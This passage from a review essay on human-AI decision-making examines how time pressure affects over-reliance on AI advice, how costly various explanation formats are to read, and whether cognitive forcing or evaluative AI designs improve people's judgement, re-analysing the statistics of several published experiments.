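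The doctors may also not have been very rushed. They had four hours, or about four minutes per patient, and the researchers meant the stacks of records to feel overwhelming. But everyone finished in time, and the median doctor had an hour to spare. The limit was a time constraint, but it's less clear whether it created time pressure. Every doctor had the same four hours, so the experiment can't show what a shorter or longer limit would have changed. Doctors did speed up, from a median of 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last, with no clear change in the weight they gave to advice.

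The meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cited in 2025 also found no significant benefit from adding explanations, but it was not limited to decisions made under time pressure.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

The pathology experiment did vary the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in a set of images, first unaided and then with AI two weeks later. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers had calculated that entering an estimate takes about seven seconds, but they raised the limit because people in a pilot test found seven too short. The image and the AI's display blurred after three-quarters of the time, and experts could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended.

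The experts saw explanations as well as advice, contrary to the earlier description of this experiment. Beside its percentage, the AI showed the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell it had identified with the most confidence, as its examples of each kind. The experts could also use a slider to put coloured dots on all the cells the AI had detected. The researchers chose to show example cells partly because people can take in a picture quickly. Every AI-assisted estimate came with these explanations, and nobody recorded who looked at them, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about explanations under time pressure.

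Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a rise or fall of roughly 4 percentage points.

The overturned judgements were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from 19 widely varying estimates, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

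Across all the images, AI advice lowered the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. The advice may therefore have reduced the effect of time pressure, although the test for this was not significant. The results were less favourable for judgements about the 25% threshold that matters for the DNA test, where advice corrected 29 wrong judgements but made 38 right ones wrong.

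### Did the countdown strengthen anchoring?

To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted the experts' final estimates to the formula

final estimate = a + b × own earlier estimate + c × AI's estimate,

where b and c show how much each source contributes. Without the countdown, b was 0.57 and c was 0.41. With it, b fell to 0.50 and c rose to 0.48. A separate measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The effect is small in practice. If the AI's estimate is 20 points above the expert's own, a rise of 0.07 in its weight moves the final estimate about 1.4 points closer to the AI's.

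This may not be anchoring in the sense of giving too much weight to the first information seen. The researchers note that moving about halfway towards independent advice is generally rational, and under the countdown the experts moved almost exactly halfway. They were also less accurate on their own when rushed, which is a good reason to give the AI more weight.

Some of the rise may come from inconsistency in the experts' own estimates rather than from the AI's influence. Quick estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next than careful ones. If so, an estimate that an expert made in ten seconds two weeks earlier predicts less well what she would say now without help. The formula gives an unreliable earlier estimate less weight, and the AI's estimate can receive some of the weight it loses. A second unaided round under the countdown would have shown how large this effect is.

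### Confirmation bias under time pressure

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same 28 people and the same images, examined confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. For example, a pathologist who wrongly estimates 40% may readily accept an AI's wrong estimate of 45% because it seems to confirm her own.

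The researchers looked at cases in which the expert and the AI had both erred in the same direction. The further the AI's estimate was from the expert's own, the further the expert's final estimate was from the AI's. The coefficient for this relationship was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that it had weakened the bias.

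A little algebra suggests a simpler reading. Suppose an expert gives the AI the same weight w in every case, whether or not it agrees with her. Then

final − AI's estimate = (1 − w) × (own estimate − AI's estimate).

The size of the coefficient is 1 − w, where w is the weight on advice. If that weight rose from 0.35 to 0.44, the coefficient would fall from 0.65 to 0.56 even without confirmation bias. The paper also reports that the same experts relied more on the AI under the countdown, which would produce a fall of this kind.

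Because this first analysis could not establish confirmation bias, the researchers added a second. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, against 0.25 for the expert's own. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. This is better evidence that experts prefer advice that agrees with them, although the separate weights of two nearly identical estimates are hard to measure. But the researchers did not run the second analysis separately with and without the countdown. So the claim that time pressure weakens confirmation bias depends on the first analysis, which can't distinguish weaker bias from a general increase in reliance on the AI. The two papers use the same data, so their findings of greater reliance under time pressure count as one result.

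### Why the results differ

Despite their differences, the experiments fit together better once one considers which answer is already available when time runs short.

| Experiment | What people had before deciding | Time limit | Change under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment, advice-first | The AI's answer | Recommended 60 seconds | Over-reliance up by 18 points |
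| The same, answer-first | Their own answer | Recommended 60 seconds, then 20 | Over-reliance up by 8 points, possibly by chance |
| Cao and colleagues | Their own answer | Separate limits before and after the advice | Less following of the AI when the last step was short |
| Haduong and Smith | Their own answer | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | With generated text, less use of right advice and more of wrong advice |
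| Rosbach and colleagues | The AI's answer, and an estimate of their own from two weeks earlier | 10 seconds | Slightly more weight on advice, no more overturned judgements |

The quickest way to finish is to accept the AI's answer in the advice-first order and to confirm one's own in the answer-first order. If time pressure pushes people towards whichever answer is already there, it should increase reliance on AI in the first case and reduce it in the second. The advice-first results and those of Cao and colleagues fit this pattern well, but the hotel-review results don't, because people gave up their own right answers. The pattern is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is drawn from a handful of experiments that weren't designed to test it. It also doesn't show whether asking people to answer first is a good remedy.

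The task also matters, because time pressure changes how useful the advice is. Without AI, the alien doctors' average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under the timer, while the AI scored 0.70 throughout. The pathologists also became less accurate without help. In both cases, it was sensible to rely on the AI more when rushed, even though doing so brings some additional over-reliance. People judging hotel reviews had no such reason to rely on it more, because they were barely better than chance and the advice was right exactly half the time, so following it more or less often could hardly have helped them.

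Finally, the experiments that found little effect mostly had the same people work with and without the time limit. If Swaroop and colleagues had stopped after their first experiment, they would have reported that time pressure did not significantly increase over-reliance. The pathologists had all worked under the countdown in the unaided round, so none were new to it when they made their AI-assisted estimates. Two weeks may have been long enough for that familiarity to fade, but the experiment had no group that could test this. The steady 7% is therefore weak evidence that time pressure leaves over-reliance unchanged. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more people, and pathologists are harder to recruit than online workers.

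### The comparison that is nearly missing

None of this establishes whether explanations help or hurt people who are short of time. To find out, researchers have to compare people who get an explanation with people who don't, both with and without a time limit. Of the studies reviewed here, only Haduong and Smith's did so, and its explanations could not show whether the advice was right. Swaroop and colleagues and the pathology researchers varied the time limit but always included an explanation. Laxar and colleagues varied the explanation but not the time limit. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave people 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI assistance, so it tested the effect of advice rather than explanations.

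One practical obstacle is that testing whether explanations change the effect of time pressure takes many participants. Suppose researchers split people evenly into four groups, with or without an explanation and with or without a timer. To measure the timer's overall effect, they compare everyone who had a timer with everyone who didn't. To find out whether an explanation changes that effect, they measure the timer's effect separately with and without explanations, then compare the two results. Each result is based on only half of the participants, so the uncertainty of the difference between them is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. An experiment with 28 pathologists is too small for this, though online experiments can recruit enough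 people.

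## Which explanations are hard work to read?

Ten seconds may be enough time to read one explanation but far too little for another, depending on how many rules or features the explanation contains, how often terms recur, whether the reader has to learn new concepts, and how much arithmetic the reader must do. In the experiments below, researchers mostly measured how long people took to read explanations instead of limiting their time.

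### A rule and six scores

Take an invented lender whose model gives an applicant a 66% chance of repaying a loan. The lender approves anyone above 60%. One tool explains the approval with two rules:

- If income is above $40,000 and there are no missed payments, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

Another tool shows feature attributions. The model's average prediction is 55%. This applicant's income adds 18 points, her clean payment record adds 12, and her years in the same job add 7. Her debts subtract 11 points, the loan size subtracts 9, and her age subtracts 6.

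With the rules, the reader looks up her income, compares it with $40,000, looks up her missed payments, compares them with zero, and reads off the answer. During these five steps, the reader only has to remember that the first condition held. With the attributions, the reader reads seven numbers, does six additions or subtractions, and compares the total with 60. During these fourteen steps, the reader has to keep a running total in mind.

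Few readers are likely to do all fourteen. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they used explanations to guess an AI's answers. Everyone who saw scores for and against an answer, shown as bars, tried to add them up, but they often looked only at the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones when the total seemed close to zero. One student estimated the total by counting how many bars pointed each way.

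For this applicant, the shortcut works because the two largest scores both favour approval. Suppose another applicant differs only in her years in the job, which subtract 7 points instead of adding 7. Her total is 52% and the model refuses her, even though the two largest bars are the same.

The two rules would also give the wrong answer for her. They lead to approval because she earns enough and has missed no payments. They are quicker to read partly because they leave out four of the six features, and shortening an explanation this way makes it somewhat less accurate.

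### Longer rules and new concepts

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured which features of a set of rules slow people down. They gave 600 online participants facts about an alien, rules describing its tastes and a recommended meal, and asked whether the meal followed from the rules. In another version, the aliens needed medicine. Using aliens kept people from relying on what they already knew about food or drugs.

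Some rules introduced a new concept. For example, one line defined "windy" to mean that the alien was coughing or checking the news, and a later line gave the right foods for a windy weekend. A reader who saw that the alien was coughing had to find the definition, remember the word "windy" and search for the rule that used it.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited another 900 people and added two tasks. In one, participants worked out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. The table shows how many seconds, on average, each change to the rules added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

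| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
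| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added the most time per item in both studies. People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rule spelled out a concept wherever it applied, as in "coughing or checking the news", than when the concept was named and defined separately. The researchers had expected the opposite. Participants may have preferred one long line to two short ones, or the separate definitions may have made the list harder to scan.

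Repeating terms across rules mattered much less. If coughing appears in four rules, the reader has to check all four, but each repetition added at most 2.4 seconds, and the effect in the 2019 study could have been due to chance. Lage and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers had focused on reducing this overlap.

Lengthening the list from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the 2018 study but only 8 or 9 seconds in the 2019 study, where the effect was statistically clear in just one of the two versions. The studies used different tasks and rules, so a figure such as "three seconds per line" isn't a reliable guide to other tools.

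The task people did with the rules mattered as much as the rules themselves. Lage and colleagues found that people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to work out a recommendation, and were less often right. This is a problem for anyone checking a model, because "Would the answer change if this were different?" is often the most useful question, as in the case of the Titanic passenger.

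Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. In the 2019 study, it had no significant effect. In the medicine version of the 2018 study, people made more mistakes with longer lists, but fewer when there were more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people slow down and think more carefully.

Neither study was likely to detect a loss of accuracy, though. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could spend more time on a hard list instead of getting it wrong. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 participants in the 2019 study.

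*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, describes pilot studies with a time limit. Accuracy was much lower in these studies because people answered as time ran out rather than risk giving no answer. The researchers expect that under a deadline the extra seconds would turn into extra errors. That is plausible, but a test would need to check whether a deadline lowers accuracy more with complex rules than with simple ones.

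### Estimating load from the shape of a chart

Many interpretability tools show charts, whose cognitive load can't be measured by counting lines of rules. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate a chart's load from its shape and to balance that load against accuracy. The method starts from the generalized additive model (GAM), which has one curve per feature, so a reader has twelve curves to study if the model has twelve features.

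Earlier research on graphs had found that people take longer to read a line when it changes direction. Abdul and colleagues therefore cut each curve at its turning points and count the pieces, which they call visual chunks. A curve that rises, falls, rises and falls again has three turning points and four chunks. Some features have a straight-line relationship with the prediction, and the software can draw these either as a straight-line chart or as a single bar whose length gives the slope. The estimated load is then proportional to

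(chunks in curves) + α × (straight-line charts) + β × (bars).

To find α and β, the researchers timed 305 people as each studied and memorised one of 27 displays with different mixtures of curves, lines and bars. They fitted the logarithm of reading time to the number of each element. A straight-line chart added about 1.8 times as much load as one chunk of a curve, perhaps because people take in several chunks of a curve together. The paper gives β as 0.686, but this appears to be the load of a bar relative to a straight-line chart. The formula's unit is one chunk of a curve, and a bar's load in that unit is about 1.2, based on the fitted values.

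Six curves with four chunks each would have a load of 24. Replacing four of the curves with bars would cut it to about 13. These estimates are rough, because chunk counts, people's age and how well they recalled the charts together explained only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

The software then looks for simpler versions of the model:

1. It ranks the features by how well each one predicts the outcome, and drops the weakest first.
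2. Among the features that remain, it turns those with the straightest relationships into bars.
3. It keeps the others as curves and smooths them to remove small wiggles.
4. It refits the model for each combination and records the estimated load and the accuracy on new data.

A designer can then choose a version with a suitable balance of accuracy and load. Abdul and colleagues tried this on four datasets. In two, some versions were as accurate as the full GAM, with a load as low as that of a simple linear model, which shows only bars. In the third, lower load meant lower accuracy. In the fourth, which covered house sales in Ames, Iowa, the linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM, so the GAM's curves added load without improving accuracy.

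### Quick to read, hard to use

The researchers then tested three displays of a model that predicts house prices in Boston. Nearly 400 people saw either the full GAM, a linear model with only bars, or a COGAM version that mixed curves and bars. Participants studied the display for as long as they liked, knowing they would have to remember it. They drew some of the relationships from memory, then got the display back and answered questions such as how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another.

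People read the bars and the mixed display faster than the full GAM, and recalled them better. But people with the full GAM answered the questions about changes most accurately, followed by those with the mixed display and then those with only bars. To use a bar, people had to multiply its value by the size of the change. One participant complained that this meant "doing a large portion of the math". With a curve, people could read the price effect at both values and compare them.

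Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with lower load help people form more accurate ideas of a model. Their recall results support this, but the results on questions about changes contradict it, and those questions are closer to what someone checking a prediction needs to do. Participants were also unusually good with charts, since only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the study passed the initial chart-reading test, so the full GAM might do worse with ordinary readers. Everyone studied the display to memorise it, so the reading times are weak evidence of how long a busy person would choose to look.

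People's own ratings would not have revealed the trade-off. They rated mental effort about the same for all three displays, and the paper is inconsistent about which display they found easiest to understand.

### Four formats for one diagnosis

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 doctors diagnosed lung diseases with the help of a chatbot that explained its suggestions with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each doctor saw 40 cases, ten per format. They had 90 seconds to read each patient's notes, then as long as they wanted to read the chatbot's advice and explanation.

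| Format | Seconds per case | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Trust (out of 5) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 93.0 | 6.87 | 4.05 | 97.3% |
| Flowchart | 105.7 | 8.35 | 3.53 | 95.5% |
| Table | 88.2 | 7.34 | 3.02 | 96.8% |
| Highlighted text | 91.7 | 7.92 | 4.17 | 96.4% |

The format affected time, workload and trust, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy. The study was unlikely to detect one because the doctors chose from only three diagnoses and were nearly always right. The best and worst formats differed by about four answers out of 220.

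Doctors' trust in a format didn't follow its workload. They trusted highlighted text most, although it was the second most tiring format, and tables least, although tables were fairly easy. Those who preferred highlighted text said that chatbots already use it and that it kept the patient's full story together. Familiarity may therefore explain its high ratings better than the quality of the explanation does.

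The decision tree was the easiest format to use, but it saved time over a table only when the AI was rarely wrong. In that condition, doctors took 79 seconds per case with trees, the fastest of any format, and 85 with tables. When the AI was wrong more often, they took 107 seconds with trees and 91 with tables. The doctors with trees may have checked the advice more thoroughly once they had reason to doubt it, or trees may take longer to check. Accuracy was too high in every condition to distinguish between these possibilities.

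Flowcharts took the longest and had the highest workload, but Chu and colleagues think this may be because they contained more boxes and paths than the other formats. A small flowchart might do better than a large tree. The researchers told the doctors to examine the explanations, so the study can't show which format a doctor would bother to open during an ordinary shift.

### Simulating a reader

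Testing every display on people is slow and expensive. One team has built two computer models of how people read explanations, so designers can find problems before they recruit anyone.

In *CoAX*, the simulated reader remembers earlier cases and compares the new one with them. The probability that it gives a particular answer is

(total similarity of remembered cases with that answer) ÷ (total similarity of all remembered cases).

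If the remembered cases with the answer "high quality" have a total similarity of 3 and those with "low quality" have a total of 1, the simulated reader answers "high quality" 75% of the time. Older cases count for less and eventually drop out of memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues adapted this model to the different strategies students had described, such as attending only to the features with the largest scores. Some students had learned patterns in the scores and ignored the feature values, which is a mistake because a feature's score depends on its value.

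*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) extended the approach to decision trees and to linear models, in which each feature has a fixed weight. Its simulated reader can choose between strategies by weighing the chance of a right answer against the time needed, much as the cost-benefit account assumes people do. The study compared the simulated reader with 340 people, who used either kind of explanation, or both together, over 27,600 trials.

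Neither kind of explanation was better overall. Weights helped most with predicting wine quality, where the relationships were close to linear, and trees helped most with mushrooms, where the relationships weren't linear. People found trees harder to apply from memory than from the screen. They also did worse when they had to change the AI's answer than when they had to predict it, as in Lage and colleagues' experiments. The simulated reader reproduced most of these patterns.

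Both models matched people's answers better than the standard machine-learning models used for comparison, which in *Rules or Weights?* included a decision tree and a linear regression trained to imitate people. The researchers scored each model by how much probability it had given to the answers people chose, and one version of the score penalised models for having more adjustable settings. The better fit is evidence that the strategies are realistic, but a model can fit better than the alternatives without reliably predicting a particular person's next answer. The strategies also came from small groups of university students working with five or six features. A designer could reasonably use such a model to pick which displays to test, but would still need to test them on people.

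### Does an easier explanation mean better understanding?

In the terms of cognitive load theory, searching for the definition of "windy" is mostly extraneous load, and people who didn't have to do it lost nothing. Reading the turning points in a GAM's curve also takes effort, but readers need the information. If house prices really do rise and then fall as a feature increases, a reader has to take in both movements to predict the effect of a change. Replacing the curve with a bar saves time but leaves out this part of the model's behavior.

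A higher cognitive load doesn't necessarily lead to better understanding. Kaur and colleagues' dashboards were tiring to use, and people understood no more with them than with static charts. Flowcharts also took the doctors time and effort, with no visible gain in accuracy.

Understanding how a model works and noticing when it is wrong are separate skills. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied both using models that predicted housing prices. Narayanan and colleagues report that, in an early version of this work (2017), people predicted a model's output more accurately when the model was small and when they could see its workings. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues, citing the 2021 paper, report that explanations can make people worse at detecting a model's mistakes.

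These results can both be true. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to a flat's price for each bathroom, and someone asks it about a one-room flat with three bathrooms. A reader who can see the formula does the sum, gets the same high price as the model and feels that this confirms it. A reader who sees only the price may be quicker to notice how strange the flat is. This is one possible reason for the finding. Extra load may also contribute, because a reader who is busy with the arithmetic has less attention left for the flat.

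Later work shows that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI. In a 2022 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, drawn paths did this for hard mazes. The paths were easy to follow and exposed the AI's errors. A short, clear pricing formula is also easy to follow, but it may not expose an absurd price, because every step can still be correct.

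## Does it help to make people think before they accept an answer?

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes a person think about a case before accepting advice. For example, a buyer who has already guessed what a three-bathroom flat is worth may notice an absurd price, even if the formula behind it is clear. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who are about to act on a first impression.

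### What each design blocks

| Design | Shortcut it blocks | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first: the person commits to an answer, then sees the advice | Adopting the AI's answer without forming one's own | One unaided decision per case, plus a second look |
| Wait: the advice appears after a delay | Accepting advice on sight | The length of the delay, in every case |
| Ask: the advice stays hidden until the person clicks | Reading the advice out of habit | A click, plus any time spent trying the case alone |
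| Partial explanation: the tool leaves out some of the reasoning | Trusting an explanation because it looks complete | The time needed to work out the missing part |

None of these methods can force a person to think. She can type a random first answer or look at her phone during the delay. On the cost-benefit account, a delay works because someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses nothing by studying the case, provided she has nothing else to do in that time.

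### Finding the carbohydrates

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs with 199 online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Participants could notice the missing food by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

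Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, and one of the two versions of this setup also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. In the three "forcing" versions, participants answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. Most participants worked under two of these conditions, with twelve scored questions in each and no time limit. The table combines the two versions without forcing into one group and the three with forcing into another.

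| Result | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I found this task difficult" (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
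| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing people to think first reduced their over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). When the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had never seen its advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but each person saw only three wrong recommendations per condition, so one design could easily be better than the others. Some of the benefit may also have come from something other than careful reading, because participants who never clicked the button to see the AI's advice could not follow it.

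Forcing raised accuracy over all the questions by only 1 point. The 19-point gain on a quarter of the questions would have raised it by nearly 5 points if accuracy on the rest had stayed the same. This implies that when the AI was right, people with forcing found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. The paper doesn't report this loss, which is calculated from rounded averages and could be due to chance.

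### Did the people who disliked it benefit most?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. People also rated the task as equally difficult with and without forcing.

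The rest of the evidence is correlational. Participants who trusted and liked a system less did better when its advice was wrong. But someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less, so the low ratings may be a result of doing well rather than a downside people had to accept in order to do well.

The researchers also divided participants by Need for Cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. With forcing, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers. It also fell among low scorers, from 50% to 37%, but that drop was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose with forcing from 2% to 11% among high scorers, but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers.

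The researchers conclude from this that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. But they tested each group separately and did not test whether the gains differed. Both groups improved significantly at finding the main source of carbohydrates, and by similar amounts: 21 points for people who scored high on liking to think and 17 for low scorers. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while low scorers' ratings did not change significantly.

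Later work makes the concern more credible. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, analysed how 142 people used different kinds of help with prescribing exercise. When help was available on request, low scorers seldom asked for it, and high scorers were more than twice as likely to ask. If advice appears only when people press a button, many low scorers may therefore get no help from the AI.

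In a 2025 experiment, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry with advice from a biased AI. Three designs meant to make them think before accepting the advice did not reduce the bias in their decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in chatbots, reports that the designs failed most clearly among people low in Need for Cognition.

### An explanation without an answer

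A tool can also withhold its recommendation altogether and show only the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used learning to find out whether people take in what they read. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Three questions, mixed in among others, turned on each fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. People answered one question unaided, one with the AI's help, and one unaided again. The measure of learning was

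(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before),

with a different denominator if the score fell. Someone who improved from 40% to 60% had made a third of the possible improvement and scored 0.33.

The researchers ran three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people. In each, they compared one form of AI help with two kinds of feedback that people received after answering.

| Form of AI help | Learning with AI help | Learning when told only "Correct" or "Not quite" | Learning when also given an explanation afterwards |
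|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers at the time, but people learned detectably only from the explanation without a recommendation. A replication of the third experiment, with 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both figures), had the same result. High scorers on Need for Cognition again gained more than low scorers, this time in a direct comparison (0.39 against 0.26).

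The most informative result is that the answer-first order failed, since it was one of the designs that had reduced over-reliance in 2021. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that committing to an answer may lead people to reflect on what they already know and stick to it, without combining it with what the AI tells them. If so, answering first can protect people from wrong advice without getting them to read the explanation.

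However, the experiments can't show whether people would spot a bad explanation, because the AI was always right. The explanations were also single sentences that led almost directly to the answer, and a chart of SHAP scores would take much more effort to read. The test of learning came only minutes later. On-screen arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design, but to the recommended meal in the other two.

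A study of advice without explanations also supports withholding the recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI.

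### Part of an explanation

De Jong and colleagues tried a milder version in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). They asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and another 210 to correct spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The researchers hoped that people given a partial explanation would have to think to fill in the rest.

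Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation but, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of the study, worked less well than the complete solution. If the gap in a partial explanation made people think, as cognitive forcing suggests, it should have worked better than a full one. The results fit Fok and Weld's theory at least as well, since it predicts that part of an explanation people can check helps more than none, and that a full one helps more than part.

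### Bluster and Prudence

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a more thorough change. He describes two imaginary friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller thinks most AI tools are like Bluster, and that cognitive forcing only delays their recommendations. He proposes tools that work like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

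His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three that are reasonably likely, without indicating which is most likely. Suppose the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. She can then ask for the same lists for melanoma.

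This way of working allows a quick first guess. Miller warns against treating intuition as a fault to suppress, because experts often use it well to find likely options. He cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. On this view, forming a guess early does no harm, and the trouble with satisficing is that people don't test their guess.

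Miller finds it "difficult to imagine" that evaluative AI would lower cognitive load, because it gives people more to consider than a single recommendation does. He also accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. At one of his talks, more than 100 people preferred Prudence and three preferred Bluster, but they were choosing between two imaginary friends and did no task with either.

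### Two tests of evaluative AI

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a test with 302 online participants, who judged whether each of twelve houses had a low, medium or high price. The tool scored each feature of a house by its weight of evidence, which in its simplest form is

log [ (chance of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false) ].

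If new kitchens are three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, a new kitchen has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high". A feature that is a third as common among high-priced houses as among the rest has a weight of −1.1, so the two cancel out in a house with both.

One group saw the model's predicted price range and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price range it supported. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three ranges. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses.

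| Measure | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence only | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole study | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People's stated probabilities were closest to the truth with evaluative AI, by a small but statistically significant margin in Brier score. The tool also greatly reduced agreement with wrong predictions, though this is partly because it never showed its predictions, so people had to infer them from the evidence.

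Time was the only sign of cognitive load that the researchers measured, and it barely differed. However, individual times varied by about nine minutes around the average, and people may have worked harder in the same eighteen minutes, which a workload questionnaire could have detected.

In a separate experiment, 95 new participants also wrote down their reasons. The researchers kept this group apart because giving reasons also makes people think. Those with evaluative AI mentioned the evidence most often. Those who saw unlabelled evidence tended to ignore it and judge by the house's features instead, which suggests that an explanation without a recommendation works only if people can easily tell which answer it supports. But evaluative AI misled people about one house, where all the evidence pointed to a medium price and everyone chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

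The other test, Kornowicz's (2024) *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence and seemed to think much as people do when given ordinary AI advice, the risk Miller had acknowledged.

### When the advice is good or time is short

The main objection to all these designs is that they use up time that a hurried person doesn't have, and may lead her to reject good advice. The results above allow a rough check of the point about good advice. Forcing raises accuracy if

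q × G > (1 − q) × L,

where q is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, G is the gain in accuracy in those cases, and L is the loss in the rest. In the 2021 experiment, G was 19 points and L about 5, so forcing would pay off only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. In the house-price experiment, people with evaluative AI agreed with right predictions about 7 points less often and with wrong ones about 21 points less often. Even if everyone who departed from a wrong prediction had found the true answer, the AI would have to be wrong about 24% of the time for evaluative AI to come out ahead.

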